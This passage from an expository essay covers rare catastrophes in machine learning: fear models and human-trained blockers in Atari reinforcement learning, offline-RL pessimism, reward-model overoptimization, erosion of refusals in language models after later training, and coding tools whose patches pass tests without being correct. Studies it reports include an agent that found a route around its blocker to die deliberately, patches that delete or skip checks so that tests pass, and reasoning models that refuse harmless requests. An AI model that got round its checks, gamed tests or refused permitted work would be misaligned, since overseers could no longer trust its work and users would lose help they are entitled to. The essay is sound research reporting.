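These results alone don't prove that forgetting is the cause, because a DQN builds its estimates on other estimates and can become unstable for other reasons. The researchers also tried an obvious remedy for forgetting, sampling catastrophes more often from memory, but the agent did no better than an ordinary DQN. In the experiment by Paul and colleagues, however, a robot learned a safer speed when damage happened more often. This may be because their method produced new damage under the robot's current behavior, which replaying old catastrophes does not do.

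### A separate network for danger

Lipton and colleagues had more success with a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps (the "fear radius"). After each catastrophe, the algorithm stores the states just before it in a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states in a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from each buffer, so states from catastrophes that last occurred millions of steps ago can still make up half of its training data. Storing the danger states takes little memory because catastrophes are rare.

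Ordinarily, a DQN trains its estimate for an action toward the reward just received plus the estimated value of the best next action. The new method subtracts a penalty:

target = reward + value of best next action − λ × F(next state)

Here F is the fear model's output, between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty could make an agent too cautious, so Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward the agent would lose. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy enters danger states with probability at most ε. With an accurate fear model, the best policy under the penalty loses at most λε in average reward. If λ is 0.5 and ε is 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. In Adventure Seeker, they set λ to 40, which raises the limit to 0.4 for the same ε. The theorem limits the lost reward but doesn't guarantee fewer catastrophes.

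All the agents with a fear model stopped dying in Adventure Seeker within 14 runs. Agents in Cart-Pole needed an earlier warning. With a short fear radius, some survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear model detected danger only in the last five moves, when the agent could no longer keep the pole from falling. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20 steps.

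They also tested the method on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the fear model increased reward and reduced deaths. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with a fear model learned quickly. That gain probably reflects faster learning rather than better memory, because the ordinary DQN had not yet learned a skill it could forget.

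In Seaquest, by contrast, where a diver shoots fish and must surface for air, the fear model raised the reward substantially, but the agent died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the game may strongly reward trading lives for points. If so, the agent could predict the danger and still accept it, because the extra points outweighed the penalty.

### Human supervisors and a learned blocker

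A fear model can learn only from catastrophes that have already happened. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent catastrophes from the start. For the first 4.5 hours of training in each of three Atari games, a person watched every frame, replaced dangerous actions with safe ones, and penalized the agent for attempting them. The researchers then trained another network, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and the blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours.

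| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

Agents without any oversight had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. A comparison agent started with the same human protection, but after that its only safeguard was a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded the best total score, so it outweighed any points the agent could gain by causing a catastrophe. This agent had far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised one, but its catastrophe rate didn't appear to approach zero in any game.

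To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the Pong agent attempted the forbidden move while the blocker was protecting it. They compared an agent that was still learning with one with fixed weights. They also compared sampling actions from the policy's probabilities with always taking the most likely action.

| Attempts per 100 episodes | Still learning | Learning turned off |
|---|---|---|
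| Random choice | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Most likely action | 7.9 | 0 |

Turning off learning reduced attempts at the forbidden move under both ways of choosing moves, though with random choice the drop was only about two standard errors. If random choice were the only cause of the attempts, turning off learning would have made no difference. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of making the forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. This variation is more direct evidence of forgetting than the DQN's recurring deaths. But turning off learning freezes the policy as it is at that moment, so a developer who did so at the wrong time would keep the 30% chance.

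In Road Runner, an early version of the blocker failed after 16 million frames. The agent could earn more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by moving on to the second. The blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but the agent eventually learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. Deaths rose almost to the rate without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

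Human time was the other obstacle, because an agent that avoids a danger also gives its human supervisors fewer examples of it. In Pong, the blocker needed about 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. At first, one in every 166 observations was an attempt, and the person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, so collecting the examples took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 of them would have taken about 110 days.

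### How forgetting adds to selection

Each of the 1,000 learners in the earlier example gave up the risky policy permanently after its first disaster. Suppose instead that a learner forgets the disaster after 9,000 trials of the safe policy. It then returns to the risky policy until the next disaster, which takes 1,000 trials on average. Over a million trials, it has about 100 disasters instead of one and spends 10% of its time on the risky policy.

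If a developer saves ten checkpoints at widely spaced times, there is a 65% chance that at least one uses the risky policy. In a 100-episode test, a risky checkpoint outscores the safe ones whenever it gets through without a failure, so the developer chooses a risky checkpoint about 61% of the time.

Hidden tail exposure can return even after training has included the disaster many times, which extends the claim about short samples. The total number of training episodes therefore overstates how much experience the final policy reflects. The premium still matters, because the learner would not return to a risky policy that earned less in ordinary episodes.

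### Later training of language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, then often train them further on tasks such as math, coding or web search. This later training may include no harmful requests, so the models' refusals could weaken, just as an agent can forget about a cliff it no longer encounters.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that reinforcement learning eroded safety much less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They tested models on 1,418 harmful prompts before and after further training. The share of harmful answers rose by about 25 percentage points on average in two models trained on example answers to math problems, but fell by about 3 points in six models trained by reinforcement learning on math or code.

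Two of the six models account for that entire fall when the published results are weighted by the number of prompts. Both started from a math model with little safety training, which gave harmful answers to 63% of the largest set of prompts. In the other four, harmful answers became 0.6 to 4 percentage points more common. The clearest comparison is between three models that started from the same 32-billion-parameter model, which gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the largest set. Reinforcement learning raised that rate to 15.7%, while the two supervised methods raised it to 27.5% and 50.3%, although the training data differed too.

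*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) follows OLMo 3, an open model with published checkpoints, through its training stages. "Instruct" is the model's ordinary version, and "Think" is the version that reasons at length before answering.

| Unsafe answers | Before safety training | After supervised training | After final reinforcement learning |
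|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, SORRY-Bench prompts | 39.0% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Instruct, AILuminate prompts | 35.4% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Think, SORRY-Bench prompts | 39.0% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| Think, AILuminate prompts | 35.4% | 13.8% | 15.3% |

Most of the improvement remained, but the rate of unsafe answers on AILuminate doubled in the Instruct version. Reinforcement learning may not have caused the increase. An intermediate stage, which trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, raised the rate in both versions, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. The stages also used different data, so the comparison can't show what caused each change.

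Ordinary safety tests may miss the erosion of learned safety behavior. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models to answer questions with a search tool. Refusal scores stayed at about 92% for Qwen models and 97% for Llama models. But under a slightly different test condition, the safety of the models' search queries was up to nearly 70% lower than before the training. Query safety fell across successive checkpoints as question answering improved, the pattern expected from drift in gradient training. Forgetting may be only part of the cause, because the reward also favored queries that closely matched the user's request, even when the request was harmful.

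Later training can also make a model refuse too much. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning with an instruction-trained model. The reasoning models refused 15.77% of harmless requests, compared with 0.52% for the instruction-trained model. On one set of prompts, they also gave stereotyped answers 11.15% of the time, compared with 1.82% for the instruction-trained model. A simple loss of caution would not explain the extra refusals.

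### Measures that slow the loss

The most direct way to prevent forgetting is to include old material in the new training. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained this way, using some of its original training data and new examples generated by the earlier model. The best measurements come from games and robots. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues started with a simulated robot arm that could do the last two of four tasks. It forgot those two while learning the first two, and ordinary training did no better than training from scratch. With a penalty for departing from its old behavior in stored situations, the robot completed all four tasks in 80% of attempts.

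A related method compares the old and new policies only in situations that the new policy reaches. In NetHack, a dungeon game, this raised the score from about 5,000 to more than 10,000. But it failed on the robot tasks, where it also kept the robot behaving poorly on the first two tasks. Both experiments concern useful skills rather than dangers, but they involve the same loss of knowledge about situations that no longer come up in training.

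Including harmful requests in later training may not be enough to keep a language model refusing them. As in the puzzle experiment by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the popular method group relative policy optimization (GRPO) learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time and GRPO compares eight answers, all eight will be refusals in 92% of groups. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a related failure on difficult prompts, where the comparisons stopped giving a useful signal and the models' unsafe answers became more varied.

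Cho and colleagues attribute the relative safety of reinforcement learning partly to the KL penalty, which keeps the new policy close to the starting one. If π is the starting probability of a type of answer, g its chance of success, and β the strength of the penalty, ideal training makes the new probability proportional to π × e^(g/β). When safe and unsafe types of answer are equally likely to succeed, the overall safety rate stays the same. For example, no answer to a harmful request unrelated to math earns a math reward, so ideal training wouldn't change how the model responds to it. However, this derivation treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so math training can alter a refusal. A penalty computed only on math prompts doesn't directly protect behavior on other prompts.

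Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, gave five models safety training and then trained them on grade-school math with many settings. The further a model moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, the more its safety score fell, though the scores of larger models fell less.

The choice of new data matters too. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) traced some of the erosion to harmless-looking examples, including failed tool calls and arithmetic told as stories. Filtering out such data reduced the success rate of an automated attack by up to 22%. Yang and colleagues instead penalized the network when its internal activity during a search moved in a direction associated with harmful queries. This restored the earlier level of safety within 200 training steps without reducing accuracy.

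Sabbaghi and colleagues propose preparing a model before the later training begins. Instead of maximizing the average reward, their method maximizes:

−λ × ln(average of e^(−reward/λ))

This gives extra weight to poor answers, especially when λ is small. With λ at 0.2, a policy that always earns 0.5 scores 0.5, while one that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability scores about 0.14. The formula comes from asking how low the reward could fall if later training moved the policy a limited distance in the worst direction.

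Models first trained with the standard method and the new method both started at 73.0% accuracy on math. After later training on code, math accuracy fell to 42.3% with the standard method and 64.5% with the new one, while coding scores were nearly equal. Models trained with the new method also kept more of their safety training after later training on math or general instructions. But the method can give extra weight only to failures that appear among the sampled answers, so it offers little protection against a danger that did not appear in the first round of training.

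## Does pessimism stop the exploitation of poorly sampled actions?

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines offline reinforcement learning as learning from previously collected data without collecting any more. A learner that keeps collecting data can encounter a forgotten danger again, but an offline learner gets no new experience. Developers use offline learning where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives the examples of medicine and driving, where health records and logs of human trips already contain many decisions.

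Such data rarely cover all actions equally well, and a learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one the data barely cover. The standard remedy is pessimism, which assigns each action a value at the low end of the range consistent with the data. Pessimism works well against poorly covered actions, but rare disasters are harder for it to handle.

### Why the highest estimate is often a mistake

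Suppose a dataset contains 400 records of a common action that is worth 1.0 on average, and one record each of ten rare actions that are worth 0 on average. Individual rewards vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for the common action will be very close to 1.0, but each rare action has a 16% chance of showing a reward above 1.0 in its only record. There is about an 82% chance that at least one of the ten does, in which case the learner picks a worthless action. With four records of each rare action, that chance falls to about 21%. With one record each of a hundred rare actions, the learner would almost never choose the common one.

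This is the optimizer's curse when some actions have fewer samples than others. Jin and colleagues call it a spurious correlation, because the learner's choice depends on the same random errors that distort its estimates. If someone chose the action without looking at the data, the errors would cancel on average.

The learners behind the hot stove effect corrected their overestimates by trying the option again. Offline, nothing corrects an overestimate.

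The problem grows when a task has many steps. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that the learner estimates an action's value by adding its reward to the estimated value of the next action. The learner's new policy chooses that next action, which may be rare in the data. If the learner overestimates the value of the best next action by 0.5 at each of ten steps, it can overestimate the first action's value by as much as 5.

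### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

A pessimistic learner ranks actions by:

pessimistic value = estimated value − penalty for uncertainty

In the example, a penalty of 3/√n, where n is the number of records, equals three standard errors, so there is about a 97% chance that all eleven estimates are off by less than their penalties. The penalty lowers the common action's score by 0.15, to about 0.85. It lowers each rare action's score by 3, so a rare action wins only if its single record shows a reward above about 3.85. The chance that this happens for any of the ten is less than 1 in 1,000, compared with 82% without the penalty.

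A short argument shows why this works in general. Suppose every penalty is at least as large as the error in its estimate. Then:

true value of the chosen action ≥ its pessimistic value ≥ pessimistic value of the best action ≥ true value of the best action − 2 × the best action's penalty

The learner loses at most twice the penalty on the best action, which is 0.3 here, no matter how many other actions are badly sampled or how large their penalties are.

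Jin and colleagues extended the argument to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backward:

1. For every situation and action, it estimates from the data the reward plus the value of the situation that follows.
2. It subtracts the penalty.
3. It limits the result to the possible range. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with five steps left the value can't be below 0 or above 5.
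4. It picks the action with the highest remaining value in each situation, and uses that value when it moves back one step.

They prove that, with high probability, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. The data therefore have to cover what the best policy does, but need to cover little else. Earlier guarantees usually required data on every policy the learner might consider. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a 2025 survey, describes this change as moving from all-policy to single-policy coverage.

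Jin and colleagues also analyze tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. They show that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K when K recorded episodes cover the best policy well, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

### Conservative Q-learning

A penalty based on counting records is impractical when an agent sees camera images, because no two situations are exactly alike. Kumar and colleagues avoid counting. Their algorithm, conservative Q-learning, trains a neural network to estimate Q, the total future reward of each action, and repeats these steps:

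1. It draws a batch of recorded steps, each consisting of a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation.
2. It computes the usual target for the recorded action, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next action.
3. It adjusts the network to reduce the following loss:

   ½ × (Q of recorded action − target)² + α × [ln(sum of e^Q over all actions) − Q of recorded action]

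4. In versions with a separate policy network, it also adjusts the policy toward actions with higher estimates.

The bracket supplies the pessimism, and α sets its strength. The logarithm is a soft maximum, dominated by the action with the highest estimate. Suppose three actions have estimates of 1, 1 and 4, and the first is the one recorded in the data. The bracket then pushes the third estimate down with a force of 0.91α and the first one up with a force of 0.95α. The squared error keeps the recorded action's estimate from rising far above its target. An action with a high estimate but no support in the data has no squared-error term to counter the downward push, so its estimate falls.

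Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a large enough α keeps the estimated value of the learned policy from exceeding its true value. In their experiments, the method helped most when the data mixed good and bad behavior. On three simulated walking robots, with data partly from an expert and partly from a random policy, it scored 93, 91 and 111 on a normalized scale, while the best competing method scored 53, 3 and 11. When all the data came from one policy, it was usually close to the best earlier methods. On the Atari game Q*bert, with 1% of the original data, it scored 14,012, while two methods without the penalty scored less than 400. But with 10% of the data, it did slightly worse than one of those methods on Seaquest and Asterix.

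### What caution costs

Pessimism can also reject a good action. Suppose another action has a true value of 1.8, and its four records in the dataset happen to average exactly that. The penalty of 1.5 reduces its score to 0.3, so the learner keeps the common action, which scores 0.85, and gives up 0.8 in every episode. With about ten records at the same average, the learner would choose the better action. But if its own behavior supplies the next dataset, it may never collect those records, as in the hot stove effect. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a general property of the method, which avoids poorly covered regions even when their true value might be high.

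Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, questioned whether theory favors pessimism at all. They studied a single choice among k options and compared rules that rank options by:

average recorded reward + a/√n

The rule is pessimistic when a is negative, optimistic when a is positive, and "greedy" when a is zero, meaning it takes the option with the highest average. All three are provably close to the best possible in the worst case, provided a isn't too large in either direction. The worst case depends on the option with the fewest records. If that option might be the best one, no adjustment to its estimate can make up for the missing data.

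The rules do differ on particular problems. Pessimism does well when the data cover at least one good option thoroughly, while optimism does well when they cover the bad options thoroughly and the good ones hardly at all, since the learner can then rule out the well-sampled options. Xiao and colleagues confirmed both patterns in simulations with 100 options. They also prove that any rule that does as well as possible on one problem does far worse than necessary on some other.

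Xiao and colleagues' results still give some reason to prefer pessimism. With two options, pessimism and optimism each do better about half the time. With ten options, if five chosen at random have abundant data, pessimism has the better guarantee in at least 99.6% of cases, because optimism can have the better guarantee only if those five are exactly the five worst. Xiao and colleagues also show that pessimism does better if one judges a rule more leniently on problems where the best option's value is hard to estimate.

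This doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues, whose guarantee is only useful when the data cover the best policy. Which side's conclusion applies in practice depends on whether the data contain good behavior. Records of experienced doctors' decisions probably do, but records of a random policy, or of people who all avoid the best option, don't. A pessimistic learner trained on such records will stick to the least bad behavior in them.

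Some recent work tries to avoid the penalty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) draws on Bayesian methods, which carry the full range of uncertainty forward. *A Tutorial* (2025) suggests that normalizing a network's internal features, or resetting the network, might replace some forms of pessimism. Those techniques may keep a network's estimates from diverging, but they can't supply information about unrecorded actions.

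### Pessimism about reward models

A similar problem arises when developers use a reward model to choose among a language model's answers. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates N answers to a question, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. As N grows, the candidates include stranger answers, and the reward model is more likely to overrate one of them.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N can work well if someone tunes N, but that it gets worse once N is too large. They also prove a limit that applies to every method. Let C measure how rarely the language model produces the answers that a good policy would give. If a good policy always gives an answer that the model writes 1% of the time, C is 100. If ε is the reward model's typical error on the model's own answers, then for any method there are problems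 on which it falls short by at least:

¼ × √C × ε

With C at 100 and ε at 0.1, this loss is 0.25 on a scale where the best answer might earn 1. Better selection can't remove it but can avoid adding to it, and Huang and colleagues developed a method that provably does. The method accepts or rejects candidates so that the chosen answers stay close to the model's usual ones, measured by the chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend. Its performance stops changing beyond a certain N instead of declining.

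Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative in practice, although Block worked on both papers. Their alternative marks down individual answers:

pessimistic score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error

The prediction error comes from a second network, which learns to reproduce some of the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. On unfamiliar answers it predicts poorly, so the penalty is large. The researchers trained it only on grade-school math problems (GSM8K), then tested it on GSM8K and two other sets. Each cell in the table shows the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy when N is 512.

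| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three sets and nearly stopped the decline on GSM8K. But on two of the three sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best (last column), which somewhat weakens the case for correcting a reward model. The experiment used one small language model and relied mainly on one reward model, so a better reward model might change this result.

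### Rare outcomes that the data do contain

Actions can also be hard to judge because the outcome that matters is rare. *Policy Learning With Rare Outcomes* (Hatamyar and Kreif, 2023) studies how to decide which families in Indonesia should get subsidized health insurance in order to reduce infant deaths. Most families lose no infant whether or not they have insurance, so most records provide little information about its effect, and estimates of that effect vary a lot from sample to sample.

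The study compared several ways of learning a rule for which families to insure, using simulated data with a known best rule. One approach estimates the effect of insurance for each family and insures those it predicts will benefit. Another builds a simple decision tree from "doubly robust" scores, which take each family's predicted effect and correct it using the prediction's error on the actual outcome. The correction divides that error by the probability of the treatment the family received. If an insured family had only a 5% chance of being insured, the error from a single death is multiplied by 20.

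The family-by-family estimates always beat shallow trees built from those scores. Trees built from the estimated effects also did better than trees built from the scores. This is probably because the estimates pool many similar families, so any one death has less influence. Bayesian additive regression trees also pool families but did poorly, although earlier work had suggested they would suit rare outcomes.

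Better estimation can help here because the data contain some deaths. In a clean record there is no disaster to pool.

### What pessimism does with a clean record

In the two-policy example, the risky policy earns an extra 0.2 per episode but can lose 500, and each policy is scored on 100 episodes. A penalty based on the number of records is the same for both and doesn't change their ranking, so the risky policy still wins 90% of the time. Xiao and colleagues point out that when counts are equal, their pessimistic and optimistic rules make the same choice as the greedy rule.

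A more refined penalty uses the variation in the recorded outcomes, on the grounds that an average of steady results is more reliable than an average of erratic ones. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews offline methods of this kind, which have sharper guarantees than methods that only count. They rest on results like the empirical Bernstein bound. In the version that Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove, if outcomes lie within a range of width R and have a sample variance of V, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

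true average ≥ recorded average − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7R ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The risky policy's clean record is 100 outcomes of exactly 1.2, so V and the variance term are both zero. Only the range term remains. With R = 500 and 95% confidence, it is 7 × 500 × 3.69 / (3 × 99), or about 43, which is more than 200 times the premium.

The next table shows the penalty after longer records without a disaster, which a policy might produce if its disaster were much rarer. The count-based column uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that doesn't depend on variance.

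| Clean episodes | Count-based penalty | Variance term | Range term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 | 0 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.04 |

Maurer and Pontil also propose a selection method that keeps the variance term and drops the range term. This is reasonable in their setting because all options have the same range, so the range term would lower every score equally. But without that term, a policy with no disasters in its sample gets no penalty. If one disaster occurs in the 100 episodes, the variance term rises to about 14. The disaster alone lowers the risky policy's score to −3.8, so the policy would lose even without the penalty.

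A variance penalty can even create drift where there was none. Suppose the risky policy has no premium, so that both policies average 1.0 when nothing goes wrong, but the safe policy's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance term lowers the safe policy's score by about 0.14 and leaves the risky policy's score unchanged when its record is clean. The risky policy then wins about 90% of tests, compared with about 45% under a plain comparison of averages. Penalizing visible variation favors policies whose ordinary results are smooth, such as selling insurance, which has very smooth results until a claim must be paid.

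So any protection has to come from the range term, and because the data don't supply R, someone has to know how bad an outcome could be. If the tester knows that the risky policy could lose 500 and that the safe policy's outcomes can't differ by more than 2, their pessimistic values are about −42.3 and 0.83, and the safe policy wins. A small known difference in range is enough, because at 100 episodes an extra 2.3 points of range cancels a premium of 0.2. But if the tester doesn't know how bad the safe policy's worst outcome is and assumes 500 for it too, its value drops to −42.5 and the risky policy again wins by 0.2.

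Knowing the range also doesn't help when policies differ only in how often disasters occur. All twenty policies in the earlier selection example can lose 500, so the range term lowers each score by 43, and the most dangerous policy still wins 82% of searches. For losses with no upper limit, which are Taleb's main concern, the term is infinite and the bound can't be used to choose a policy.

Where the range term works, it can make selection very cautious. If the disaster rate were one in a million, the risky policy would be worth 1.1995, making it a better choice than a safe policy known to pay exactly 1.0. But it would need about 21,500 episodes without a disaster before its penalty fell below the premium. If the tester knew that the only bad outcome was a loss of 500, the rule of three would reduce that number to 7,500.

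The guarantees for offline learning depend on the range in the same way. Jin and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, and Huang and colleagues assume a known maximum. Xiao and colleagues' assumptions imply a variance of at most 1, while the risky policy's is about 250. Kumar and colleagues' theorem requires α to grow in proportion to the largest possible reward or loss. A developer who estimated the range from data with no disasters would set it near 1, and the resulting guarantee would hold only if disasters were impossible. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* shows that many conservative methods amount to planning for the worst environment in some set. If no environment in the set contains the disaster, the plan will not account for it.

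Penalties for unfamiliarity have a different weakness, since a dangerous action may be familiar. Yu and colleagues' method would not penalize a typical-looking answer that causes serious harm once in 1,000 uses. In conservative Q-learning, the penalty on a policy that always takes the same action is proportional to 1/s − 1, where s is that action's share of the data. Suppose a hospital trains a delivery robot on records of porters who took a blind corner fast on 90% of their trips and slowed down on the other 10%. With α as the constant of proportionality, the penalty is 0.11α for always going fast and 9α for always slowing down. If the records contain no collisions, the penalty therefore further favors going fast.

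## Do finite test suites favor code with hidden faults?

Programmers judge code much as the testers in earlier examples judged policies, by running it a limited number of times and checking the results. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a test suite might cover twenty of them. The rest are like episodes that nobody scored. Most code is deterministic, though, so repeating the same tests won't expose a fault that only other inputs trigger.

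A small test suite can work well for a programmer who writes one program to a specification and then checks it, but it works less well when a computer searches for any program that passes. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and in all three of its tests the largest number happens to come last. A programmer who has read the specification would be unlikely to write code that returns the last item. But a search that tries short programs first will find that code before it finds a correct program, and will stop there because the tests pass.

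### How often a passing program is wrong

Let c be the chance that a candidate program is correct, and f the chance that it is faulty but passes every test. If the search keeps the first candidate that passes, and the tests accept all correct code, then:

chance that the result is faulty = f / (f + c)

If 1 candidate in 1,000 is correct and 9 in 1,000 are faulty but pass the tests, the program that the search returns will be faulty 90% of the time. More attempts make the search likelier to return a program but don't change this percentage.

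Even so, the tests help, because a candidate picked without them would be faulty 99.9% of the time. A plain pass/fail suite therefore produces missed exposure rather than drift, because a faulty program that passes scores the same as a correct one. A risky policy in the financial examples needed a premium to beat a safe one, but a faulty program only has to be easier to find. Shortcuts often are, because they are shorter or there are more of them.

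Drift requires another condition, such as a score that also rewards speed or some other quality the fault improves, tests that reject correct code, or a search that uses test results to shape its next candidates.

### Early evidence from automated program repair

Some of the first evidence comes from GenProg, RSRepair and AE, tools that fix bugs by trial and error. Each starts with a program and a test suite with at least one failing test, then tries small changes, called patches, until every test passes. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the patches these tools had reportedly found in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

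| Tool | Bugs reportedly fixed | Bugs with a patch that gave the right output on every test | Bugs correctly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

The first drop, from 55 to 18 for GenProg, came from errors in the test scripts. Some scripts ignored the program's output and checked only that it ended without reporting an error. This counts as a wrong score under the three-cause test. The second drop, from 18 to 2, came from inputs that the suites didn't include.

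Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed properly run tests, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. Deleting the misbehaving code makes the failing test pass, and often no other test checks what that code was supposed to do. Some patches removed useful features or opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, at least as many of each as any of the other tools.

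They also added tests that exposed the wrong patches and reran GenProg on the same bugs, and it found no patches. In the formula, the new tests reduced f to about zero but couldn't raise c, which was already close to zero. A later repair tool could reach correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could reach only 3 of those patches.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, published the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the problem with a second set of tests that the repair tools never used. They collected 998 buggy student programs from six small C assignments. The instructor's tests guided the repairs. The second set came mostly from a program that generated inputs to exercise every branch of a model solution.

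GenProg found at least one passing patch for 466 of the 778 programs that failed some of the instructor's tests, but the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. When a program already passed most of the instructor's tests, GenProg and RSRepair (which the study calls by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) were more likely to break working behavior than to fix anything.

Patches improved when the tools used a larger share of the instructor's tests. Although the generated tests covered every branch, patches guided by them did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches guided by the instructor's tests did on the generated tests.

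However, the students' own fixes also overfit the instructor's tests, and the tools did no worse than the students. Anyone who works toward a pass count can produce overfitted code. The assignments were tiny, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger software.

### Audits of coding benchmarks

Researchers have found similar faults in code from language models by adding tests to existing benchmarks. HumanEval, an early benchmark, has 164 short Python problems. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced an extended version, HumanEval+, and found a significant amount of wrong code that the original tests had accepted. The extension adds about 764 tests per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). But a version 47 times smaller was about as effective, which suggests that the choice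 of inputs matters more than their number.

SWE-bench uses real bug reports from 12 Python projects, and SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined three AI tools' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark ran only the test files that developers had changed along with the original fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

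They then generated new tests to compare each passing patch with the developers' own fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A difference isn't always an error, so they inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the tools' success rates by a little over 6 percentage points.

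One of the wrong patches resembles GenProg's deletions. When automatic evaluation was off, a geometry function rejected valid points and gave an error about imaginary coordinates. The AI tool's patch skipped the check in that mode. This removed the reported error, but the function now accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

Benchmark tests can also reject correct code. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The share is probably lower across all 500 problems, because the audit concentrated on those that models failed. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and Epoch AI now rates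 the benchmark "Flawed".

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a newer suite in which coding agents revive abandoned software. The researchers found 28 defects in their own checkers, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. They may have found more wrongful rejections than wrongful acceptances partly because people usually investigate failures rather than passes.

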